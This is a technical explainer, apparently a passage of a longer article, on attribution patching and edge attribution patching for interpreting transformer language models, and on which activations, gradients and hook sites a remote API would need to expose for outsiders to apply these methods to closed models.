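# Activation gradients needed for attribution patching through a remote API

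## Activation patching, gradients and remote access to a model

Attribution patching is a method for estimating how much each internal part of a language model contributes to a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a trained neural network performs. The method approximates an older experiment, activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one internal value of the model with another and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching is faster because it uses gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes inside the model. Anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers set by training) can compute those gradients on their own hardware. However, the owners of many of the most capable models do not release the weights, and outsiders can use these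 models only through a remote interface, or API, that takes in text and returns text.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. Layers communicate only through this stream.

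Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream, called a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the token's query with the token's own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, then scales the results. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream. Software usually joins the averages from all the heads in a layer and does the output multiplication in one step. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as running each head separately and adding up the results, so a researcher can treat a head as a separate component even when the program never computes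 its contribution separately.

MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers sit between the attention layers and process each token separately. An MLP layer multiplies the residual stream vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get its output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" for each value just after the non-linear function.

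Modern models normalize the input vector before every layer. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and other newer models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction. Either way, the divisor depends on the whole vector, so a change in one entry slightly alters all the others. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by a final matrix to produce a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

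Much of the early work used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

| Component | What it holds | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer | Token vector plus all earlier outputs | 768 |
| Normalized layer input | The same vector after rescaling | 768 |
| Query, key or value of one head | Inputs to the attention calculation | 64 each |
| Attention weights of one head | How much the head takes from each token | One for each token so far |
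| Head output before the output matrix | Weighted average of the values | 64 |
| MLP neurons of one layer | Values after the non-linear function | 3,072 |
| Output of an attention or MLP layer | What the layer adds to the stream | 768 |

### Swapping one activation

The standard example is the indirect object identification task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues built it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) from sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Their metric was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026) still used the task on GPT-2 small, to look for internal signs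 of wrong answers.

Activation patching needs two prompts to compare. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" as the clean prompt and changes the second "John" to "Mary" for the corrupted one. This one-token change flips the right answer from "Mary" to "John". The metric for both prompts is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so it is high on the clean prompt and low on the corrupted one. The effects of whatever the two prompts share, such as the grammar that makes a name likely at this point, mostly cancel out.

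The experiment takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out as follows. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the metric. In the third run the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved clean value and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. The result goes on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1:

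effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, a patch that brings it to 0 has an effect of 0.5. A patch that merely damaged the model until it gave both names the same logit would also get 0.5, so Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend checking the separate logits as well. They still trust the logit difference more than other metrics because it is close to linear in the residual stream, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

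When Nanda patched the residual stream at each layer and token in turn, the information about who was giving the bag was at the second "John" in the early layers and moved to the final token around layers 7 and 8. Patching single heads gives more detail but can miss heads that matter. Wang and colleagues had identified 26 heads that carry out the task, using a more laborious variant that patches only particular routes between components. Zhang and Nanda patched the heads one at a time, averaging over 500 prompts. With the logit difference as the metric, they detected three of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, but only one of the three main heads that copy the right name to the output. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a component does not matter, and even a perfect approximation to activation patching would have the same weakness.

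The swap can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising and the first version denoising, and they warn that the two are not symmetric. If a behaviour needs components A and B together, restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing, while breaking A alone in a clean run destroys the behaviour. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, and breaking one has no effect. For a gradient method, the choice also determines which of the two prompts the backward pass runs on.

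### One forward pass for every activation

Each patched activation requires a forward pass, a complete run of the model from input to output. On Nanda's 14-token prompt, patching the residual stream of GPT-2 small at every layer and token takes 168 passes. Patching each head at each token takes 2,016, and patching each neuron at each token takes about 516,000. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1,200 heads, the heads alone would take 120,000 passes on a 100-token prompt.

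*AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts each neuron at each token position as a separate component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, has 2.7 billion of these components, or roughly 2.6 million per token. Patching each one separately would take 2.7 billion forward passes for one pair of prompts, and researchers usually want an average over many pairs.

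Researchers don't have to patch exhaustively. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches, such as the residual stream at each layer, and going into detail only where these show an effect. Kramár and colleagues grant that cost is no obstacle with short prompts and large components. But a coarse patch can hide two neurons in the same layer whose effects cancel, and finding them takes finer patches, for which cost becomes a problem. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, also cites cost as the reason for avoiding exhaustive patching.

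### What a backward pass computes

Gradients can avoid the repeated runs. After a forward pass has produced the metric, a backward pass calculates the derivative of that single number with respect to the quantities that went into it. It applies the chain rule one operation at a time, from the output towards the input.

Take a single matrix multiplication inside the model, y = xW, where the row vector x is the incoming activation and W is a weight matrix. Suppose the backward pass has got as far as y and holds g, the derivative of the metric with respect to y. Two products follow:

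- gradient for the activation x: g times the transpose of W
- gradient for the weights W: the transpose of x times g

Training uses the second product to adjust the weights. It also needs the first, which becomes the new g for the preceding operation and lets the pass reach earlier layers. A training run therefore computes activation gradients all the time in order to get the weight gradients. Each product takes about as much arithmetic as the original multiplication, which explains the usual estimate, given by Nanda and in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. A program that doesn't need the weight gradients can skip the second product and avoid much of that computation.

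A weight gradient has one number per weight and adds up the contributions of all tokens in the prompt, so it doesn't show each token's contribution separately. An activation gradient has one number for each entry of the activation at each token. Attribution patching holds the weights fixed and estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the activation gradient by the difference between the activation's clean and corrupted values.

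PyTorch, the most common library for this work, calculates activation gradients during the backward pass but discards them by default. Its tutorial *Understanding requires_grad, retain_grad, Leaf, and Non-leaf Tensors* demonstrates this on a toy layer with three inputs and two outputs. After the backward pass, the gradient for the weights is available, but the gradient for the layer's intermediate result is `None`. Calling `retain_grad` on that result before the backward pass makes PyTorch keep its gradient. Discarding these gradients by default saves memory, as a user explains in the PyTorch forum thread *Understanding where gradients are stored in backward*.

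A second precondition, which matters more for a remote service, is that PyTorch must record the operations during the forward pass. It can't run a backward pass without this record, and it builds the record only when some input or weight is marked as requiring gradients. Without that mark, the tutorial's call for a backward pass ends in an error. A server that only generates text doesn't need the record, which takes up memory for as long as it exists. To offer gradients, the owner would have to run the model in a different mode from the one that serves ordinary customers.

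The backward pass must also start from a metric that is a single number and changes smoothly with the logits, such as the logit difference. Accuracy and the rank of the right answer change only in jumps, so their gradients are zero almost everywhere.

### What a text interface returns

An ordinary API offers none of this. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create a model response*, callers send text, images or files and get text back. They can also request some additional output, including web and file search results, an encrypted version of the model's reasoning tokens, and log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it produced and to some alternatives). The list includes no activations or gradients. Even log-probabilities are not always available. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote an error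 message saying that reasoning models do not support them, though one user got some from GPT-5.1.

If the API returns log-probabilities, an outsider can measure the metric itself. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant shared by every token in the vocabulary, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. If the API returns log-probabilities for both "Mary" and "John", two requests give the clean and corrupted values of the metric.

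A text API gives users no access to the computation between input and output. An activation gradient describes how the metric responds when one activation changes slightly and everything else that feeds into the output at that point is held fixed. A user of a text API can change only tokens, and can't change them by small amounts. Replacing "John" with "Mary" alters activations in every layer, at that token and at later ones.

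More requests would not help either, because models with different internals can produce the same outputs. If a model has a spare head that contributes nothing, one could make it a copy of a working head and halve the output matrix of both. Together, the two heads would add to the residual stream exactly what the working head used to add alone, so every text and every log-probability would stay the same. But the original head's contribution would be halved, and the spare head would supply the other half. Elhage and colleagues similarly note that one could rotate the residual stream, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. The rotation would change the activations and their gradients.

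So the gradients have to come from a machine that holds the weights. A few research systems compute them for remote users, mostly on models whose weights are public. For a closed model, the question is what the owner's interface must provide for an outsider to use attribution patching and the more accurate methods that followed it: which activations and gradients it must return, which changes to the forward and backward passes it must allow, and how much of each run it must keep in memory.

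## 2023: one backward pass scores every component

Nanda developed attribution patching at Anthropic in early 2022 and published it in 2023, with code that runs it on GPT-2 small. The two prompts in a patching experiment differ in one detail, so swapping a single activation between them should usually change the model's computation only slightly. A straight line often approximates a complicated function fairly well over a small change, and the activation gradient gives the slope of that line.

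Researchers had already used the product of an activation and its gradient for pruning, which removes parts of a network so that it takes less compute to run. *PerforatedCNNs* (Figurnov et al., 2015) used it to estimate how much an image network's loss would change if one activation were set to zero. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov et al., 2016) derived the same score for whole channels of an image network, and *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel et al., 2019) applied it to the attention heads of transformers. Nanda replaced the zero with the activation from a matched prompt, so that the score reflects one detail of the input rather than everything the component does.

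### A straight line in place of a rerun

Take the corrupted run and pick one activation, a. Let m(a) be the metric as a function of that activation alone. The prompt, the weights and every value that doesn't depend on a stay as they were, and the later layers respond to whatever value a takes. Activation patching measures m(a_clean) − m(a_corrupted) by running those later layers again. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve m with its tangent at a_corrupted:

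m(a_clean) ≈ m(a_corrupted) + (a_clean − a_corrupted) × m′(a_corrupted)

Most activations are vectors, and for a vector the estimated change is a sum over its entries:

score = sum over i of (a_clean,i − a_corrupted,i) × ∂m/∂a_i

The derivatives come from the corrupted run. Dividing the score by the difference between the clean and corrupted metrics puts it on the same scale as the result of activation patching.

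Activation patching needs a separate run for each patch, but attribution patching takes all its derivatives at the unpatched corrupted run, so one backward pass through that run supplies them all. The procedure requires a forward pass on the clean prompt, and a forward and a backward pass on the corrupted prompt. Each score then takes only subtraction, multiplication and a sum.

A model with two activations shows how well this works. The first activation is a, the second is b = a², and the metric is a + 2b. In the corrupted run, a and b are both 1, so the metric is 3. The backward pass gives b a gradient of 2. It gives a a gradient of 5, the sum of 1 from a's direct effect on the metric and 2 × 2a = 4 from its effect through b.

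| Patch | Change | Gradient | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a from 1 to 1.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.08 |
| a from 1 to 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 18 |
| b alone from 1 to 1.44 | 0.44 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The error for a is twice the square of the change, so a change ten times as large gives an error a hundred times as large (8 instead of 0.08). *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the leading part of the error in a real model also grows with the square of the change. The estimate for b is exact because the metric is linear in b.

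The result for b has a practical counterpart in MLP layers. Patching a neuron just before its non-linear function has the same true effect as patching it just after. Kramár and colleagues chose the value after the function because the metric is closer to linear in that value, which makes the estimate better. An interface for attribution patching should therefore have a hook site just after the non-linear function.

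### Which scores add up

Because the estimate is linear, a researcher can add the scores of components that do not feed into one another. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the layer's score is the sum of the heads' scores. Likewise, the scores of an MLP layer's neurons add up to the score of the layer's output, and a head's scores at each token add up to its score for the whole prompt.

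Adding scores from different layers does not give their joint effect. In the small example, a scores 1.0 and b scores 0.88, for a total of 1.88, but setting a to 1.2 and b to 1.44 together changes the metric by only 1.08. Setting a to 1.2 already moves b to 1.44, so the sum counts the route through b twice. The same error occurs when adding the score of a head in layer 7 to that of a head in layer 8 that reads from it, or the score of a head's values to the score of its output.

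A researcher can avoid the double counting by splitting the residual stream into the token vector and each earlier component's output. For the stream entering layer 8, they multiply each part's clean-minus-corrupted difference by the stream's gradient at that point. These products add up to the stream's score, but they differ from the components' ordinary scores because they leave out each component's effect through the layers between it and layer 8.

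The true effects of patching heads may not be additive, even where the estimates are. Patching two heads together adds an interaction between them, which Zhang and Wang write as an extra term for each pair. If either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, patching one into the corrupted run has a large effect, and patching both achieves little more. The sum of their scores then overestimates the effect of patching both.

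Averaging scores over many prompt pairs can also hide the effect of a head that raises the metric on some pairs and lowers it on others. Kramár and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of each pair's score before averaging. Absolute values do not add up the way signed scores do, so a researcher who wants both kinds of total needs the signed score for every pair, and an interface that returned only an average would be less useful.

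### The minimum request

For a researcher who reaches the model remotely, the formula translates into a short list of inputs and outputs:

- two prompts whose tokens line up position by position
- a metric that the server can differentiate
- a list of hook sites
- the activations at those sites from both runs
- the gradients at those sites from the run that receives the patch

The prompts have to line up token by token because the calculation subtracts the activation at each position in one prompt from the activation at the same position in the other. If "Mary" were one token and its replacement two, every later position would be off by one. A user therefore needs to know how the model splits text into tokens. Nanda notes that building pairs of prompts that line up takes a lot of work.

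Besides being smooth, the metric must have a nonzero gradient in the unpatched run, or every component gets a score of zero. Nanda suggests that the metric can also be an internal value, such as the value of one neuron or the attention a head pays to a particular token, to trace what produced it. This shortens the path between the component and the metric, which should make the straight-line estimate better. To support internal metrics, the server would have to let the backward pass start at an internal hook site as well as at the logits.

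Only the run that receives the patch needs a backward pass. The other run just supplies replacement values, so the server can process it without recording its operations. Some experiments don't need a second prompt. To estimate the effect of setting an activation to zero, the researcher multiplies the activation by its gradient and reverses the sign. Nanda's "attention attribution" computes this product, without the sign change, for the attention weights on a single prompt. It is easy to apply to any text, but it doesn't cancel out the computation that two matched prompts would share. On the indirect object task, it seems to pick up some heads that help the model predict that a name comes next, along with those that determine which name.

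The list contains no weights. The server uses them in the backward pass, and their influence is already in the gradients that it returns. A single head illustrates this. Let z be the head's output before the output matrix W, so that the head adds zW to the residual stream, and let g be the gradient of the metric with respect to that addition. A researcher with the weights could score the head in the residual stream by multiplying the change in zW by g, entry by entry, and summing. By the rule for matrix multiplication, the backward pass gives z the gradient g times the transpose of W. Multiplying the change in z by that gradient produces the same number:

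(Δz W) · g = Δz · (g Wᵀ)

In GPT-2 small, the left side uses vectors of 768 numbers and requires W, while the right side uses vectors of 64 numbers, which the server can return without revealing W directly. The same holds for any component whose activation and gradient are available. The user can do the remaining arithmetic on a laptop, or the server can do it and return one score per component.

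### Which run needs the backward pass

Nanda patches clean activations into the corrupted run, so the gradients come from the corrupted run. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same arrangement. Kramár and colleagues patch in the other direction and take the gradients from the clean run. The activation difference is always the new value minus the old one, so reversing the direction also changes its sign.

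The choice can change the estimate a lot. In the small example, patching a from 1 to 3 has a true effect of 18, but the estimate is 10. Patching it from 3 back to 1 has a true effect of −18, but the gradient at a = 3 is 13, so the estimate is −26. The estimate is too small in one direction and too large in the other because the gradient at a = 1 differs from the gradient at a = 3. In a language model, the true effects also differ in size, because all the other activations come from a different prompt.

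The gradients from the two runs have the same shape, so a program that mistakenly multiplies the activation difference by the wrong set produces plausible scores and no error message. A remote interface should label each set of gradients with the prompt it came from.

Kramár and colleagues found some evidence that the effects of patching clean activations into the corrupted run are harder to approximate than those of the reverse. On the indirect object task, their improved version of the method did notably worse in that direction, and they had no satisfactory explanation. A user who wants both directions can get them with one more backward pass. The server then has to record operations during both forward passes, and the total compute rises from the equivalent of about four forward passes to about six.

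### The saving in GPT-2 XL

Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching's three passes take about as much compute as four forward passes, so Nanda estimates that the method is about 30,000 times faster for one pair of prompts.

Nanda concedes that this comparison is somewhat unfair to activation patching. A researcher who starts with coarse patches can patch each head at all tokens at once, which takes 1,200 passes, and attribution patching is then only 300 times faster. But attribution patching's three passes also score every query, key, value and neuron. For the 2.7 billion neuron positions that Kramár and colleagues counted in Chinchilla 70B, the speedup is nearly 700 million times.

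Checking the results reduces the saving somewhat. Nanda recommends using attribution patching to find candidates, then patching those for real. Checking the top 100 components adds 100 forward passes, still far fewer than 120,000. This check catches components whose scores are too high, but not important components whose scores are too low to make the list, so missed components are the more serious error. To support the check, the server must also let a remote user overwrite an activation during a forward pass.

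### Results on GPT-2 small

Nanda ran both methods on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and plotted the estimates against the true effects. The estimates were good for the outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights of single heads, and for the outputs of whole attention layers and every MLP layer except the first. Together they were accurate enough to recover the main outline of the set of heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. The estimates were poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer, although the residual stream scores still showed roughly where the information was.

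The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small seems to act as an extension of the token vectors, and later layers read its output where one would expect them to read the token itself. Because tokens are discrete, the model has learned to handle the vectors for "John" and "Mary", but training did not require it to behave smoothly between them. The slope at one name therefore gives little information about what happens at the other.

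Some heads in GPT-2 small are backups that take over when a head that copies the right name stops working. Their attention shifts during a patch, and the effects largely cancel over the full step from corrupted to clean. The slope at the starting point is still steep, so these heads score high under attribution patching but not under activation patching. Nanda sees this as partly an advantage, because it draws attention to heads that a researcher might otherwise miss.

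The results come from one task, one small model and prompts that differ by a single name, which are favourable conditions for a method that assumes small changes. Nanda calls the project incomplete and offers only guesses about other settings. The method should do best near the end of the model and on changes such as an attention weight rising from 0.3 to 0.7. It should do worst at the token vectors, on behaviours that depend on a few MLP layers, and where a crucial attention weight starts close to 0 or 1, because the slope there is close to zero. Later measurements suggest that the errors can be very uneven. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

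### Freezing the normalization divisor

Nanda attributed the poor residual stream estimates mainly to normalization. Apart from its learned scale and a constant factor, RMSNorm divides a vector by its length. Making the vector longer or shorter doesn't change the result, so the derivative in the vector's own direction is zero. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) derives a closely related result for LayerNorm, where almost none of the sum of each entry times its gradient at the layer's output remains at its input.

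This does little harm when the patch is one head's output. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions, so two unrelated vectors in it are nearly perpendicular, and only a small part of the patch lies along the stream's own direction. A residual stream patch, however, replaces the whole vector. This includes removing the old vector, but the derivative along the old vector's direction is zero, so removing it adds nothing to the estimate.

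Suppose the old vector is (1, 0) and the new one is (0, 1). Both have length 1, so the correct output after normalization is (0, 1). The tangent gives (1, 1), which adds the new vector without removing the old one. The final normalization made residual stream estimates near the last layer inaccurate, though Nanda had expected them to be almost perfect because little besides a matrix multiplication remains between there and the logits.

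The proposed fix is to treat the divisor as a constant during the backward pass, leaving the forward pass unchanged. In the example, the estimate becomes the new vector divided by the old length, which gives the correct result, (0, 1).

Freezing the divisor can also make the estimate worse. Kramár and colleagues analysed an artificial model that does nothing except divide a vector by its length, and they measured each estimate's distance from the correct output. The following cases, worked out from their formulas, both start from the vector (1, 0):

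| New vector | Error with ordinary gradient | Error with frozen divisor |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.012 | 0.094 |

In the second case, the vector hardly turns but gets shorter. Normalization undoes the shortening, and only the ordinary gradient accounts for this. Freezing gives no error when the old and new vectors have the same length. It also helps when the angle between them is more than 60 degrees (a cosine similarity below 1/2), except in some unusual cases where the new vector extends further in the old vector's direction than the old vector does. It mostly hurts when the two vectors are close together. Kramár and colleagues concluded that freezing would generally not help with heads and neurons but would probably help with the residual stream. They did not test this on a language model.

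A later experiment casts doubt on this explanation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares GPT-2 small with two fine-tuned versions, one of which has no LayerNorm. If normalization were the main obstacle, residual stream estimates should be clearly better in the version without it, but they were not. The experiment removed LayerNorm and retrained the model rather than freezing the divisor in an existing one, and the retrained model may rely more on other non-linear steps. Still, the result suggests that freezing the divisor alone will not make residual stream scores reliable.

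Later methods, including *RelP* (2025), have adopted the frozen divisor anyway. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives a different reason for freezing it. When one component's output shrinks, the divisor shrinks too, so the contributions of all the other components grow. This compensation can hide the first component's importance, and freezing the divisor removes the compensation from the gradient. Activation patching does include the compensation, however, so a score with a frozen divisor no longer estimates quite the same quantity.

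A remote user can't freeze the divisor once the backward pass has run. The gradient at an early layer has already passed through every later normalization, and undoing their effect would require the model's weights. The server could offer frozen divisors as an option for the backward pass. It could also make the divisor a hook site and let the user overwrite it with its own saved value, which is how Nanda does it in the TransformerLens library. The number stays the same, but the software no longer has a record of how the model computed it, so no gradient flows back through it.

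## Late 2023: scoring the connections between components

A component's attribution score doesn't show which earlier components it depends on or which later ones use its output. Wang and colleagues had traced several such connections in the indirect object task. For example, some heads in GPT-2 small write information about the repeated name, which the heads that copy the right name use to decide which token to attend to. Nanda had already pointed out that attribution patching could score the connection between any two heads. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extended the method to connections between components, which it calls edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every edge and keeps the highest-scoring ones as a candidate circuit, a small set of components and edges that carries out the behaviour.

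### One gradient for all the edges into a component

Patching an edge changes less than patching a component. Suppose A is a head in layer 7 and B is a head in layer 9. Patching A changes what every later component reads. Patching the edge from A to B changes only what B reads:

B's patched input = B's original input − A's original contribution + A's replacement contribution

Everything between A and B keeps its original output. B's new output then affects the rest of the model as usual.

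EAP estimates the effect of this patch with a dot product at each token, added up over the prompt:

score(A → B) = (change in A's contribution to the residual stream) · (gradient at B's own input)

Syed and colleagues explain why a single backward pass is enough for all the edges in GPT-2 small, which number in the tens of thousands. For an edge from component A to a later component B, B's input is the sum of the token vector and the contributions of all earlier components, so a small change in A's contribution changes B's input by the same vector. The derivative of the metric for that edge is therefore the derivative at B's input, and every other edge into B has the same derivative. The backward pass already computes it on the way to the earlier layers.

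For example, suppose the gradient at B's input is (2, −1). If A's contribution changes by (0.5, 0), the edge from A to B scores 1. If another head's contribution changes by (0.5, 1), its edge to B scores 0, even though its contribution changed more.

### Separating what each head reads

Edge attribution patching (EAP) treats a head's query, key and value as separate endpoints, because an earlier component can influence which positions a head attends to or what it copies from them. In GPT-2 small, the 12 heads of one layer therefore have 36 inputs, and EAP needs the gradient at each of them.

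An ordinary program doesn't compute these gradients separately. All the heads in a layer read the same residual vector, so the backward pass produces one gradient for that vector, the sum of the 36 terms. Suppose a change in some direction would raise the metric by 3 through one head's query and lower it by 3 through another head's value. The summed gradient in that direction is zero, so both edges seem unimportant.

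A gradient taken from the residual stream combines even more effects, because every later layer also reads that stream. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) addressed this problem in a non-transformer language model by giving each layer its own copy of the stream to read, so that patching one layer's input didn't also patch the inputs of later layers.

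The same approach works for heads. The `use_split_qkv_input` setting in TransformerLens' *HookedTransformerConfig* gives each head its own copies of the input, with hook sites on them. The forward pass output is unchanged, but the backward pass computes a separate gradient for each copy. The setting is off by default to save memory.

At the other end of the edge, EAP needs each head's contribution to the residual stream, but most programs compute only the total for the layer. A second setting, `use_attn_result`, computes the contributions separately before adding them up. It is also off by default, and according to the documentation it can use a lot of memory in large models.

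The alternative is to save shorter vectors and convert them later. The gradient at a head's query has only 64 numbers in GPT-2 small. Multiplying it by the transpose of the query matrix gives the gradient at the normalized input, and carrying that back through the normalization gives the gradient at the head's own copy of the residual stream. For the upstream head, multiplying the change in its output by the output matrix gives the change in its contribution. The following counts are for one token in one layer of GPT-2 small:

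| Quantity | All heads summed | Separate, full length | Separate, before conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients at attention inputs | 768 | 27,648 | 2,304 |
| Head outputs | 768 | 9,216 | 768 |

The short vectors take much less space, but the conversion needs the model's weights.

### What a client without the weights lacks

A researcher can score a single attention head without the weights, but scoring an edge from head A to head B involves vectors from two different heads. The change in A's output has 64 entries in A's coordinates, and the gradient at B's query has 64 entries in B's coordinates, so multiplying them entry by entry gives a meaningless number. The calculation has to go through A's output matrix, the normalization before B, and B's query matrix, and a remote client has none of these.

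The server could do the conversion and send the full-length vectors. It could also take the dot products itself and return only the scores. *How To Do Patching Fast*, a post that introduces the AutoCircuit library, describes a neat way to do the second. The program attaches a number, called a mask, to each edge:

B's input = original input + sum over earlier components of (mask × change in contribution)

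With every mask at 0, the model runs normally. The derivative of the metric with respect to an edge's mask is the change in the upstream component's contribution times the gradient at B's input, which is the edge's EAP score. PyTorch can therefore compute the scores in the backward pass. If each edge has one mask for the whole prompt, it gets one score. To see at which tokens an edge matters, a user needs a separate mask for each token.

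Masks also make exact edge patching easy, since setting a mask to 1 applies the full patch. But the server has to store every component's full contribution vector from the other prompt. In GPT-2 small, there are 157 of these vectors per token, each with 768 numbers, and the program keeps a second array of the same size for the current run.

Some models need an extra step. According to TransformerLens, Gemma 2 normalizes the output of each attention and MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream. The divisor depends on all the heads in the layer, so multiplying one head's output by the output matrix no longer gives that head's contribution. The server has to carry the change through this second normalization too. A client would need this detail of the architecture even if it had the matrices.

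### Shared key and value heads

In many newer models, several query heads share one key head and one value head, which saves memory when the model generates text. A layer with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads has 32 query inputs, 8 key inputs and 8 value inputs, or 48 in total, compared with 96 without sharing. This halves the number of edges into the layer's attention heads. The number of edges out of the layer stays the same because each query head still produces its own output.

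TransformerLens supports both ways of counting. By default, it keeps one key and one value per shared head and copies them only when calculating attention. With the setting `ungroup_grouped_query_attention`, it computes a separate key and value for each query head from repeated copies of the weights, which restores the list of 96 inputs.

The separate version shows which of the query heads makes a shared key important. It also allows patches that the real model could not produce, such as changing a key for one query head while the other three in its group still use the old one. The gradient at the shared key's input is the sum of the gradients at the four copies, so the shared edge's score is the sum of the four separate scores. A remote interface has to indicate which version it returns, or the user could mistake a difference in how the scores are grouped for a difference between models.

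### How many edges there are

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when the components are attention heads and whole MLP layers. This counts the edges into every query, key and value, every MLP layer and the final output. Actually patching each edge takes a separate forward pass, which Syed and colleagues found required too much compute on GPT-2 small.

EAP avoids the extra passes but still has to take a dot product for each edge at each token. For T tokens, L layers, |N| components and a residual stream with d entries, Kramár and colleagues put the number of multiplications at

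d × T × (1 − 1/L) × |N|² / 2

The formula counts every pair of components in different layers, including pairs that can't form an edge, such as two queries. The more detailed breakdown covers only possible edges. In a model with H heads per layer, each pair of layers has H + 1 outputs in the earlier layer and 3H + 1 inputs in the later one. For Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, this comes to about 4 billion multiplications per token. Comparing the components can therefore take more computation than a forward pass, which needs roughly one multiplication per weight, or 2.8 billion.

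The number of edges becomes unmanageable when each neuron is a separate component. Kramár and colleagues calculate that the neuron-to-neuron scores would outnumber the weights in the MLP layers by a factor of

(L − 1) × (neurons per layer) / (4d)

In GPT-2 small this factor is 11, which gives about 620 million scores. In Chinchilla 70B, which has 80 layers and 2.6 million neurons, the factor is 79. That gives about 3.4 trillion scores for one pair of prompts after summing over tokens, or nearly 14 terabytes at four bytes each. Kramár and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest scores or those above a threshold. On a remote service, the server would have to do this filtering before sending any scores.

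A researcher can also make the graph coarser. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) treats each attention layer and each MLP layer as one component. GPT-2 small would then have only 325 edges, and the server would not have to separate the heads, though it would still have to separate each layer's own input from the shared residual stream. The coarser graph can't show which head in a layer matters. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso likewise ran EAP on whole layers of Mamba, using one hook site before each layer and one after it.

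### Why the caller must choose the metric

EAP fails completely when the metric is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Researchers often use it to measure how much a patch changes the model's whole output. It suits exact patching because it works on any task and doesn't require the researcher to name a right and a wrong answer.

Let p be the original model's next-token probabilities and q the patched model's. The gradient of the KL divergence from p to q with respect to the logits is q − p. EAP takes its gradients before any patch, when q equals p and the divergence is at its minimum of zero. The backward pass therefore starts from a vector of zeros, and every edge gets a score of zero.

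The problem arises because EAP, as Syed and colleagues set it up, patches corrupted activations into the clean run, where q and p start out equal and the gradient of the distance between them is zero. So they had to use metrics designed for each task, such as the logit difference. If a researcher instead patches clean activations into the corrupted run and measures the distance from the clean output, q and p differ at the start and the gradient is usually not zero.

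An owner therefore can't solve this problem by offering one general measure of change. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso call the best choice of metric an open question whose answer may depend on the task. The exact choice may matter less among metrics that have a useful gradient. Kramár and colleagues compared three metrics on the indirect object task in Pythia 12B and found some evidence that attribution patching is not sensitive to which one is used.

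A simple interface could let the caller assign a weight to each vocabulary token, and the server would use the weighted sum of the logits as the metric. This covers the logit difference, with weights of 1 and −1, but not metrics based on probabilities. To support any smooth metric of the output, the server could return the logits, and the client could calculate the metric's gradient with respect to them and send it back to start the backward pass. The server would have to keep the computation graph between the two requests or repeat the forward pass.

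### The comparison with ACDC

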